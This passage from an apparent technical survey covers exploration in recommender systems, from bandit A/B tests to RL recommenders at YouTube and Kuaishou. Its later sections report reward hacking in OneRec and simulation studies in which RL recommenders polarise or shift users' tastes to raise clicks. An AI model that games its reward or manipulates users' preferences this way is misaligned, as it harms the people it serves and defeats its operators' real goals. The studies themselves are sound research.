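They first used this design to test a simple, non-bandit system. It reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos similar to what the user had watched before. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to compete like any other. The researchers then counted how many videos went on to succeed without the reserved slots.

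| Positive reactions after leaving the reserved slots | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration raised the number of videos that passed each of the three-month thresholds by about half, so it found future hits as well as modest successes. The gap between the groups widened over time because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that caught on. But the table does not show that viewers were better off. Viewers in both groups presumably had about the same amount of time to watch, so much of the attention these videos gained probably came from other videos.

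The neural linear bandit had a much smaller effect on the catalogue. In a test with the same design, it increased the number of videos with more than 100 positive reactions in seven days by 5.33% and the number with more than 1,000 by 5.66%.

In a six-week A/B test on 0.3% of traffic per group, the bandit increased positive reactions to videos less than an hour old by 1.49% and to videos up to three days old by 2.55%. Users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, which a larger catalogue can't explain because both groups shared the same one. The researchers suspect that the bandit helped people discover new interests, and that people prefer fresh videos on this service.

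### From a smaller catalogue to the value of exploration

To link the size of the catalogue to users' satisfaction, the Google researchers hid a random share of it from some users for four weeks. They hid a different set of videos from each person so that no video disappeared entirely. They also had the system nominate more candidates, so that the ranking stage had as many to choose from as before. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the share hidden, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The researchers conclude that exploration helps users in the long run by enlarging the catalogue the system can draw on.

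One gap in the inference is that a random cut removes proven favourites along with obscure videos, while exploration adds videos that users were doing without. The similar gains at all three long-term thresholds partly answer this objection, because they suggest that exploration finds big hits about as often as they occur in the existing catalogue. But losing a tenth of a catalogue may still hurt more than gaining a tenth helps, and the researchers accept that the benefit may level off. The reverse experiment also doesn't measure what users lose while the system explores.

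A later experiment helps to put a size on the benefit. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, at Snap, hid a random 10% of the catalogue from each viewer in one group, and viewing time fell by 1.18%, give or take 0.71 points. Hiding 5% had no detectable effect. They explain the small losses with a model in which the recommender shows the best match it can find, so that losing an item matters only if it was the best one. The share of engagement lost is

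L = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of the catalogue that remains and α is larger when exceptional matches are rarer. For viewing time, they estimate α at 14.9.

If the same formula held for growth, a catalogue with 10% more usable items would raise viewing time by about 0.6%, and one with 50% more would raise it by about 2.8%. These gains would be worthwhile for a large service, but the estimates assume that the new items are as good as the old ones and that the system can tell which users they suit. Any viewing time lost to exploring would also have to be subtracted, though a service can limit that loss by exploring in only a small share of its slots.

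The appendix to *Long-Term Value of Exploration* gives more direct evidence that exploration improves later recommendations, without relying on the argument about catalogue size. An ordinary A/B test trains both groups' models on the same pool of data, so neither model gains an advantage from exploration. The researchers instead trained one model only on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations, and another only on data from users who had not. They then served both models to new groups of users without any exploration. The model trained on exploratory data satisfied its users more, and its lead kept growing over three months. The test measures the benefit of exploration rather than the net gain, because it leaves out any loss of satisfaction among the users who supplied the exploratory data.

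### What the split itself does

Splitting the catalogue can itself reduce viewing of new content. Shen and colleagues gave every group the same recommender and varied only the share of creators whose new content viewers could see. Viewers limited to 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new content and finished 19.0% fewer of the stories than viewers who could see 70%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

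This loss affects both groups in a split experiment, so it mostly cancels out of the comparison. But the experiment then measures the benefit of exploration on a service with a much smaller catalogue than the real one. An extra good video may be worth more where good videos are scarce, so the experiment could overstate that benefit.

Gudmundsson and colleagues rejected the split for Pinterest for this reason among others. Pinterest would have had to divide its images, videos and products consistently across search and recommendations, and the harm to users would have limited how many experiments it could run at once. Instead, they show one group of users only items created before the experiment began. The comparison group also sees new items, but the system hides an equal number of randomly chosen items from it, so both catalogues are the same size. The comparison therefore measures what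 new items add, separately from the effect of a larger catalogue.

In 2025, access to new items increased shopping sessions by 18.5%. Gudmundsson and colleagues describe this as 5.3 times the gain in other sessions in North America and 8.3 times the gain elsewhere, which implies gains of about 3.5% and 2.2%. The experiment measures the combined value of new items and the system that finds them, so it can't show how much of the gain came from exploration. Some new items would have reached an audience without exploration, and the comparison with a frozen catalogue also includes the benefit of stocking this year's fashions.

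Spotify keeps to ordinary A/B tests. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* describes a bandit as a product feature that needs testing like any other. A bandit usually maximises one number, and a recommender that plays only familiar songs can raise listening today while reducing discovery. The results Spotify cares about most, such as whether people still subscribe weeks later, also arrive too late for a bandit to adjust quickly. An A/B test can track several measures at once, but it doesn't measure what exploration adds to the catalogue that both groups share.

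### Getting more from each exploratory showing

Recent work tries to get the same benefit from fewer showings. Most recommenders look for the best item for a given user, and a new item may never be anyone's best. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, ask instead which users suit a given new item. Their system, on a large short-video service at Google, ranks new videos for a user as before and then removes any video for which

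predicted chance that this user is satisfied < μ − 2σ

where μ is the video's estimated satisfaction rate so far and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, both from a Beta distribution like the one in Thompson sampling.

The filter becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. If three of a video's first ten viewers liked it, then, ignoring the starting values, μ is 0.30 and σ is about 0.14. The system stops showing the video only to people whose predicted chance of liking it is below 2%, so almost everyone remains eligible. If 30 of the first 100 viewers liked it, μ is still 0.30, but σ is about 0.046 and the cut-off rises to 21%.

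In a live test that split both users and videos, the number of videos that the main system could recommend rose by 10%, even though exploratory showings fell by 20%. Each exploratory showing therefore did more to widen the range of videos available to recommend. Two measures of satisfaction also rose, by 50% and 40%, presumably for the exploratory videos alone.

The filter relies on the ranking model's predictions about new videos, which exploration is meant to correct. If the model wrongly predicts that football fans will dislike a cooking video, the filter may keep the video from them, and the mistake will never appear in the log. The filter also brings back exposure bias. As it removes users who seem unlikely to enjoy a video, the video's satisfaction rate rises, which raises the cut-off and can narrow the audience further. A small uniform sample would show whether this was happening.

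Better predictions can also reduce the need to explore. Pinterest's ranking models relied heavily on an item's past engagement, which a new item lacks. Gudmundsson and colleagues hid this engagement data at random during training, so the models learned to use an item's content, and they added better descriptions of images. On the page of related images, such changes to the ranking model's inputs increased engagement with little-explored items by 18.5%. The simple UCB bonus added 3.1%, and replacing it with a neural linear version added another 5.3%. These percentages sum the gains from separate launches, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a service should fix its model's bias against new items before it uses more showings to explore them.

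A little exploration may also change nothing. Luo and colleagues model a platform that revises its policy only when new evidence is strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks of changing it, so a few reactions may not correct a wrong estimate. In their explanation, the celebrity sleep reminders provided enough evidence at once to pass that threshold. This accidental exploration was worthwhile in terms of engagement, although it defeated the campaign's purpose.

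## Reinforcement-learning recommenders and how they learn from logs

The survey of recommender biases by Chen and colleagues lists reinforcement learning (RL) alongside random data as a way to break a feedback loop. Unlike a bandit, an RL recommender accounts for how each recommendation may change what the user does next. However, it still has to learn from people's reactions, most of which are in logs that earlier recommenders produced, and planning ahead does not remove the bias in those logs.

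### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats a session as a Markov decision process. At step t the user is in state x_t, which covers fixed facts about the user (such as age), the context, and a summary of what the user has seen and done. The system shows item a_t, the user reacts, and the system records a reward r_t. The user's next state, x_{t+1}, depends partly on what the system showed. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the item, so the state has to include everything from the past that affects what happens next.

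The system tries to maximise the discounted return:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a user could watch a funny clip for five minutes and leave, or watch a three-minute episode of a series and then four more episodes, one at each later step. With γ = 0.9, the series has a return of 3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66), or about 12.3 minutes, against 5 for the clip. With γ = 0, the comparison is 3 against 5, and the clip wins. That is how a bandit would see it.

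Early reinforcement-learning recommenders were small. Ie and colleagues mention a shopping recommender from 2005 and a web navigation system from 2007, which handled hundreds of items and a few thousand users.

RL methods fall into two main families. A value-based learner estimates Q(x, a), the return to expect from showing item a in state x and continuing from there. After each step, the method called Q-learning moves its estimate towards

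r + γ × max Q(x′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best item in the next state, x′. Pages of several items make this hard, because ten items from a pool of 1,000 can form about 2.6 × 10²³ different pages. Ie and colleagues assume that a user picks at most one item and that only the pick affects what follows. The value of a page is then the average value of its items, weighted by how likely the user is to pick each one. They tested this on YouTube's homepage, where it significantly increased engagement compared with a recommender that predicted only immediate reactions.

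A policy-gradient learner adjusts the policy directly. In REINFORCE, a classic method of this kind, the adjustment is

gradient = Σ R_t × ∇ log π(a_t | x_t), summed over showings

where ∇ log π(a_t | x_t) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make item a_t more likely. If a video led to a long and happy session, the method makes the system more likely to show that video in similar states. If nothing followed, the return is zero and nothing changes.

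### What a skewed log does to the learner

The best-documented RL recommender of this second kind ran at YouTube. Chen, Beutel and colleagues describe it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). They chose REINFORCE because value-based methods often need a lot of tuning and tend to become unstable when a neural network estimates the values.

A program learning a board game can play against itself millions of times. YouTube's engineers could not train their recommender this way because they had no simulation of viewers that was realistic enough. They had to show a video to a real person to find out how that person would react. They also could not update the policy after every reaction, because data arrived in batches covering several hours. Much of that data came from other recommenders on the site that followed very different policies.

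The formula above assumes that the policy in training chose the items itself. If engineers apply it to someone else's log, the policy settles at

π(a) = r(a) π₀(a) / Σ r(a′) π₀(a′), summed over all items a′

where π₀ is the logging policy. An item's probability therefore depends on how often the old system showed it as well as on how good it is. In one of the YouTube team's simulations, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. According to the formula, the new policy shows the best item only 4.5% of the time, exactly as often as the worst. Its average reward is 5.5, when always showing the best item would earn 10.

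This is still better than the logging policy, which averages 4. If the service sampled its recommendations from the new policy and retrained on the results, the average would rise again, to about 6.6, and keep rising, so the loop would slow learning but not stop it. But if the service always showed the item with the highest probability, it would settle on an item worth 5 or 6, and the next log would contain only that item.

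### Correcting YouTube's logs

The remedy is to multiply each term in the gradient by the item's importance weight:

gradient ≈ Σ [π(a_t | x_t) / π₀(a_t | x_t)] × R_t × ∇ log π(a_t | x_t)

An exact correction would also multiply in a ratio for every later recommendation in the session, but such products vary enormously. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current recommendation, which reduces the variation but adds a small bias. In the simulation, the weighted version learned to show the best item even though the log favoured the worst.

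Like other forms of reweighting, this can't correct for bad luck. Without weights, the new policy would show item B, the better item with the unlucky start, about 1% of the time, because B has one click to item A's 100. With weights, the policy would learn from click rates, which are 5% for B and 10% for A, and would eventually stop showing B. The correction therefore makes exploration more necessary, because the policy can drop an item completely based on what may be very little data.

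YouTube's log did not record propensities. Many recommenders had contributed to it, some outside the team's control, and some always made the same choice in the same state. The team therefore estimated the propensities by adding a second output to the neural network. This output predicts what the whole mixture of recommenders would show a user in a given state. It trains on every video shown, while the main policy trains only on videos that earned a reward. Both use the same description of the user's state, but only training the main policy changes that description. A separate network for the propensities needed more computation and worked no better.

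The team estimates propensities even though the recommender never randomises. They argue that if it always showed one video in the morning and another in the afternoon, then over the whole day it might as well have chosen between them at random. This holds only if viewers want the same things at both times, because otherwise the method would count a difference in taste as chance.

The team also capped the weights:

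w = min(π / π₀, c), with c = e³, or about 20

Suppose the new policy would show a video 30% of the time and the old policy showed it 0.1% of the time. The correct weight is 300, but the cap reduces it to 20, so each showing counts for a fifteenth of what it should. The bias the cap leaves therefore affects the videos the old policy showed least.

### Recommending several videos at once

REINFORCE, as described so far, learns to pick one item, but YouTube needed to recommend a set. In another simulation, the team gave two of ten items rewards of 10 and 9 and the other eight a reward of 1, and asked for two recommendations. The standard correction put almost all the probability on the best item, so the probabilities no longer reflected how much better the second item was than the rest.

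To fix this, Chen and colleagues imagine drawing K times from the policy and removing duplicates. An item with probability π then appears in the set with probability

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

The system should maximise the reward of the whole set, so the gradient uses α in place of π. This multiplies each update by an extra factor:

λ = K (1 − π)^(K − 1)

With K = 16, the factor is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 0.01, which has only a 15% chance of appearing in the set. A good result therefore pushes its probability up nearly 14 times as hard as it would without the factor. At a probability of 0.3, the factor is about 0.08. The video is already 99.7% likely to appear, so further good results hardly change its probability, which leaves room for other good videos to gain some. The factor falls below 1 at a probability of about 0.17, when the video has a 95% chance of appearing.

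The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video in the set and that a video's expected return does not depend on the other videos in the set. Both assumptions are doubtful when ten cooking videos on a page compete for the same viewer. But they keep the problem manageable, because without them the system would have to learn about every possible set.

### Random draws near the top

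Chen and colleagues ruled out epsilon-greedy exploration because, with millions of videos to draw from, it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations and annoy viewers. They used Boltzmann exploration instead, which makes better-looking videos more likely. The policy describes the user's state and each video by a list of numbers, and the better the lists match, the higher the video's score:

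π(a | x) = exp(score(a) / T) / Σ exp(score(a′) / T), summed over all videos a′

This function is called a softmax. A higher temperature T makes the draw more random. If one video scores 2 points more than another, the system is 7.4 times as likely to draw it when T = 1, and 2.7 times as likely when T = 2.

Calculating this for millions of videos on every visit would take too long, so the system first finds the M videos that best match the user, with M much larger than the number it needs. It applies the softmax only to those. In practice, it always includes a few of the best matches and draws the rest at random.

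This explores much less than a uniform draw, and the system learns less about its worst mistakes. A video that the model badly underrates falls outside the best M, so this recommender never shows it. Other recommenders on the site might still show the video and put it in the log, but otherwise the log has no support for a policy that would show it. The softmax also ignores uncertainty. If B and a video that has failed 10,000 times have the same score, the system draws them equally often, whereas Thompson sampling would favour B.

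### The live experiments

Chen and colleagues tested each part in turn on live traffic. Their main measure was viewing time.

| Change tested | Compared with | Change in viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing videos at random from the softmax | Always showing the top videos | Not significant |
| Adding exploratory data from 5% of users to training | Training without it | +0.07% |
| Importance weights | No weights | Not significant |
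| Top-K factor, with K = 16 | Importance weights alone | +0.85% |
| Loosening the cap from about 20 to about 148 | Cap of about 20 | −0.52% |

These figures cannot be added up, because once a change succeeded it became part of the system that the next experiment used for comparison.

The first result suggests that the random draws did little harm to the people who received them. It doesn't measure the benefits, because both groups used a model trained in the same way. For the second experiment, the team divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. They trained one model on data from the large group and the first small group, neither of which received random draws. They trained another on data from the large group and the second small group, which did receive them. Each model had the same amount of data, and exploration in the second small group could not improve the model used for the first,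 which avoids the problem that hides the benefits of exploration in an ordinary A/B test.

The gain of 0.07% is statistically significant but very small, about two and a half seconds a day for someone who watches for an hour. However, only about one training record in 19 came from exploring users, and the team expected a larger gain once everyone received random draws. The 0.07% is a net gain, since it already accounts for any viewing time lost to the draws.

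Importance weights nearly tripled the share of the recommender's nominations that came from outside the most-nominated videos. Viewing time did not change significantly, although people watched 0.53% more videos. The team took this increase as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more, but it could equally mean that they watched shorter videos or gave up on them sooner. When the top-K factor later raised viewing time by 0.85%, the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%, so whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on which measure is used.

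The top-K factor brought the largest gain. In further tests, setting K to 1, which removes the factor, reduced viewing time by 0.66%, and setting it to 2 reduced it by 0.35%. A value of 32 did about as well as 16, and 8 did slightly better (+0.15%). The gain seems to come more from filling a page well than from reducing feedback loops. In the test of the cap, allowing weights of up to 148 reduced viewing time, even though larger weights remove more of the bias.

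### How far this breaks a loop

The rise in nominations from outside the top ranks is the best evidence here that correction weakens a feedback loop. A video no longer gained as much just because the old system had shown it often. However, the recommender only nominated videos. It was one of many that did so, and a separate model ranked all the nominations before viewers saw any of them. If that model ranked familiar videos higher, many of the new nominations would not have reached viewers.

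The test groups for the weights and the top-K factor were also so small that the new policy trained almost entirely on data from the system it was meant to improve on, not on the results of its own choices. The experiments therefore show the effect of correction on one round of learning from another system's log. A feedback loop involves many rounds, and the team did not report whether viewing became less concentrated over months of running the corrected system.

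Finally, the system added up rewards over only 4 to 10 hours. It could learn that one video leads to another in the same evening, but it was nearly as limited as a bandit in learning about longer-term outcomes, such as whether a year of cooking videos changes someone's tastes or whether a person who watches a lot tonight will cancel next month.

### Recommenders that write out their choices

The YouTube experiments used a system from before 2019. Much recent work on RL for recommendation uses generative recommenders, which work like language models but generate items instead of sentences. Kuaishou's OneRec gives each video three codes that run from broad to specific. The model takes a user's history and generates the codes of a video to recommend. By mid-2025 it was handling about a quarter of requests in the company's main feeds, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

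Engineers first train such a model to predict which videos people received and watched. The OneRec team see the drawback clearly: the model can only learn the range of videos that the older recommender chose to show, and so can't do much better than that recommender. They use RL to get past this limit. An earlier version, in *OneRec* (2025), used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs. The later version works as follows:

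1. For a random 1% of users, the model generates 512 videos each.
2. A second network, the reward model, predicts how well each video would suit that user, and turns this into a single score.
3. The system calculates each video's advantage, A = (score − average score) / standard deviation, over the 512.
4. Training makes videos with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The generator can propose items that the old recommender never would have, but users never see the 512 videos, so the system collects no new evidence about them. Their scores come only from the reward model, which learned from logged behaviour. If that log contains one click in 20 showings for item B, the reward model will probably give B a low score however often the generator proposes it.

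The score also doesn't always reflect what people want. In one experiment, the team used the predicted chance that someone would view a video as the reward. Generating the candidates with the latest version of the model instead of the original raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but time spent in the app by only 0.04%. The team blame slight reward hacking, meaning that the model learns to score well in ways that don't help users. They call their reward system "very rudimentary".

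In live tests, RL with the full reward model still increased time spent in the main app by 0.26% and in a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, by 0.22%. The team count a 0.1% change as significant. But OneRec's own top choices only matched the existing recommender (+0.01% in the main app). It beat the existing recommender by 0.54% when the reward model picked from the candidates at the moment of recommending. Much of the advantage therefore came from the reward model's selections, which depend on the old logs.

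### Learning from real reactions again

The successor, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), can learn without the reward model, using people's reactions to videos they were actually shown. It compares the time a user spends on a video with the time they spent on earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter score +1, those with an explicit "dislike" score −1, and all others score 0.

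This brings back the problem that Chen and colleagues faced at YouTube, because many of the videos came from the older recommender. The log holds the probability with which OneRec generated each video it chose, but the older system is too complex for anyone to calculate its probabilities. For the older system's videos, Kuaishou's team therefore set the ratio between the new and old policies to 1, which in effect applies no correction and leaves that system's biases in the data. YouTube's engineers instead estimated the missing propensities, despite the risks of doing so.

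They also tested what happens when the model learns from its own recommendations. The total amount of data stayed about the same.

| Change compared with the first OneRec | Only the old system's videos | With OneRec's own videos |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Videos viewed, Kuaishou | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | −4.98% | +6.39% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.16% | +0.35% |
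| Videos viewed, Kuaishou Lite | −2.23% | +0.58% |

Data from the model's own choices is clearly more useful for training it, at least for engagement over the period of a test. This data includes the current model's mistakes, which an old log may not. This corresponds to the loop in the ten-item simulation that keeps improving as long as the system keeps trying different items.

OneRec may not try enough different videos. In a separate group, which made up 1% of traffic, the second version handled every request. Likes, comments and shares all rose sharply, but views of cold-start videos, those too new to have much of a record, fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite. Cluster density, as the team call it, rose by 11.7% and 7.9% respectively, which presumably means recommendations bunched more closely around the same kinds of video. The team describe both trends as concerning.

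These large effects are what one would expect from a system that exploits its knowledge well and rarely tests the unknown. A new video has no reactions yet, so nothing rewards the model for showing it. But the experiment can't establish that RL was responsible, because the second version also had a new architecture and the team did not test the two changes separately in this group. The first OneRec also used RL, and the team had reported that it improved the treatment of new videos.

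### When the log contains one right answer

Other companies tune generative recommenders with RL too. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) lists systems at Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest as well as Kuaishou, and describes the practice as standard. It also identifies a side effect that brings exposure bias back in a new form.

In one set-up, the model generates 16 candidates for a user and receives a reward of 1 if one of them is the item the user chose next. The other 15 get a penalty. Researchers first used this training method in mathematics, where an answer that doesn't match the right one is wrong. In recommendation, a candidate that doesn't match may still be a good item that the user never saw or happened not to choose that day. The candidates are the model's best guesses, so the penalty falls on the items most likely to suit the user. It also lowers these items'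 scores for other people with similar histories, some of whom would have chosen them.

The team trained models on five sets of Amazon reviews. On office products, RL raised a standard measure of top-ten quality from 11.6% to 12.6%, but the share of users whose next item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The other four datasets also showed a loss further down the list, though a much smaller one. This loss matters because many services use the generative model only to pick hundreds of candidates for another model to rank. Most published tests cover the first ten results, where the loss doesn't appear.

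Removing the penalties eliminated the loss, but also the gain in the top ten. Keeping only the penalties at least tripled the loss. The researchers' remedy keeps the penalties and adds a term that preserves the original model's ordering of items outside the 16 candidates. On office products, this recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 percentage points lost and kept the gain in the top ten.

The datasets contain no randomly shown products, so the test has the same limitation as the training. An item counts as correct only if the user later chose it from what Amazon and other influences had put in front of them. The test can show that RL gives low ranks to items people later chose, but not how many items it ranks low that they would have liked but never came across.

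### Optimising a reward model, and exploring

A reward model can give several candidates a good score, so it avoids treating every unchosen item as wrong. But it still depends on the log. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train recommenders against a reward model that stays fixed throughout. The "exploration" in the title refers to their study of training methods, not to recommenders trying out items. They warn that reward models learn from feedback shaped by exposure bias, popularity and earlier recommenders, so a system can earn higher scores from the reward model while inheriting its blind spots.

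One of their comparisons suggests that RL may add little in this setting. They compared their RL method with knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's predictions and involves no RL. Across three datasets, each method did better on six of the twelve measures. This was a single run, but the result makes sense. If nobody collects new reactions, both methods can learn only what the reward model already contains, and RL is the more complicated way to do it.

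Some systems mix the two sources. *RedMall* (2026) describes an online shopping recommender whose reward adds real feedback from the logs to a model's predictions of clicks and purchases. The real feedback can correct some of the model's errors, but only for products that customers have seen.

Most of these systems also optimise less for future rewards than the term "reinforcement learning" implies. In OneRec, the model learns to produce a sequence made up of the three codes of one video. Each video is rewarded separately, with no discounted return from the rest of the session or from later visits. The second OneRec report lists optimising long-term value directly as future work. YouTube's older recommender, which had a horizon of a few hours, was closer to reinforcement learning as defined at the start of this section.

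In OneRec's first version, "exploration" means generating more candidates for the reward model to score, which is different from what it means for a bandit. In the second version, the service picks videos with beam search, which looks for the highest-scoring codes and adds no random draws of its own. Real exploration, in which people receive items because the system's predictions about them are uncertain, is better documented in bandits such as the one in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. The effect of generative recommenders on feedback loops has had little attention. According to *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), researchers had judged these recommenders mainly on accuracy and efficiency, without studying how they affect content diversity over many rounds.

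Some RL recommenders do experiment on users. *UnifiedRL* (2024) describes one that chooses how to combine predictions of, for example, watching time and likes into each video's final score. To explore, such a system adds random noise to its formula, so a user might get a feed that gives unusual weight to likes. Like a bandit that only ranks videos, it can't bring back anything that earlier stages have filtered out. On the platform described in the paper, collecting enough exploratory data for one round of training often took five days or more with the usual method. Too much noise made the recommendations noticeably worse, and some users left.

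## What reinforcement-learning recommenders can do to users, and what they cost to run

A recommender that plans ahead can raise its future reward either by learning what a person likes or by changing the person's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Clicks and watch time count the same in both cases, so the training objective does not favour learning tastes over changing them.

### How changing a taste can pay

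Suppose a news app makes two recommendations to a reader who clicks on calm stories 40% of the time and angry ones 30% of the time. Seeing one angry story raises the reader's chance of clicking on a second one to 60%. Calm stories have no such effect.

| First story | Second story | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Calm | Angry | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Angry | Calm | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
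| Angry | Angry | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 |

A reinforcement-learning (RL) recommender that maximises total clicks, with later clicks weighted by a discount factor γ, opens with the story the reader likes less whenever 0.3 + 0.6γ is more than 0.4 + 0.4γ, or when γ is above 0.5. The same kind of calculation can favour the first episode of a good series over a funny clip. It counts only clicks, so it doesn't distinguish a viewer who comes to enjoy a series from a reader who gets angrier.

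A one-step learner shows the calm story because 0.4 is higher than 0.3. It maximises only the first click, so it is not rewarded for changing the reader's chance of a second. It may still change that chance by accident. If it shows one angry story in order to explore, the reader's click rate for angry stories rises to 60%, and from then on they are the better choice even for this learner.

### Three studies with simulated users

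The main studies of this incentive all use simulated users, whose tastes the researchers programmed to respond to recommendations. These studies can show whether a learning method finds and uses such an effect, but not how strong it is in people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it ever makes a different choice from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' preferences. In their simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Every article from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit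 of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that opposing views can polarise people.

A Q-learning recommender trained on five kinds of user spent most of the first quarter of a session with left-wing users identifying their political leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it mainly showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, mostly got centrist articles.

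Showing right-wing articles to a strong-left user could increase total clicks. A strong-left user who sees only left-wing articles clicks on about 12 of the 30. If ten right-wing articles were enough to push that user to the 75% limit, the user would click on one of those ten and 15 of the remaining 20, for a total of 16.

A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for ten articles and then sticking with the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the Q-learner kept settling on the polarising strategy even though a safer one did about as well. But about three of the crude recommender's ten random articles would also have come from the opposing side, so some of its success may be due to the same effect.

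If planning ahead is the problem, engineers could use one-step learners. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether such learners stay short-sighted. In the paper's simplest test, a learner can "cooperate", which loses it half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step, or "defect". A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and plain gradient-trained learners almost always did.

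The result changed when the researchers tuned the learners with population-based training, which runs many copies and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and so survived, even though no single copy looked ahead.

Q-learning failed even without such tuning. With the discount factor set to zero, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which scores 0, with defecting after defecting, which scores −0.5.

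Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing users a topic increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster. They tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news site simulation.

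A company selects in a similar way when it runs month-long A/B tests on versions of its one-step recommender and keeps the one that does best. The effect is probably weaker because the company compares far fewer versions, but it could still occur even though the recommender has a one-step objective.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how far different recommenders shift simulated users' tastes. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130°, but the researchers made users' choices most predictable when their tastes were near 270°, so that a recommender could earn more reward from users there. They scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if all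 their recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL recommender earned 31% more engagement than the one-step version, but with items that had no value to users when judged by their original tastes. The one-step recommender also changed users' tastes a lot, though less. Adding the other two scores to the objective penalized this drift and kept tastes much closer to the original ones. Carroll and colleagues report "slightly lower engagement" with the penalty, but engagement was 30% lower than for RL without it. They also say they chose a setting in which RL would act on its incentive to manipulate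 users, and that this wouldn't happen in every real setting.

### How far feeds move real people

One reply to these simulations is that a recommender has little control over any one person, who also has friends, habits and other sources of news. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports this with four experiments on 8,883 people. Participants chose what to watch next on a copy of YouTube's interface. In one version, most suggested videos took the same side on gun control or the minimum wage as the last video watched, while in the other, half did. The slanted version changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the study cannot rule out effects from months of use.

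A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on its algorithmic or chronological feed. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

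Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. A recommender's effects on users may therefore continue after they stop using it.

People can also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user with opinion x₀, on a scale from −1 to 1, who keeps getting content with opinion u₀. If the user always clicks, their opinion settles at

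η x₀ + (1 − η) u₀

where η measures how strongly they hold on to their original view. With η at 0.6, someone who starts at −1 and sees only content at +1 ends up at −0.2. If the same user gradually cuts back on clicking, their opinion returns to −1. But this defence requires people to notice the pull, and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random.

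The X experiment is fairly good evidence that a feed can change some political attitudes within weeks. It did not compare RL with other methods, and it does not show that the system changed people's views because doing so increased engagement. The simulations show that an RL recommender would exploit such an effect if it existed and were large enough to detect, but nobody has yet shown this happening on a real service.

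### Shortening the horizon

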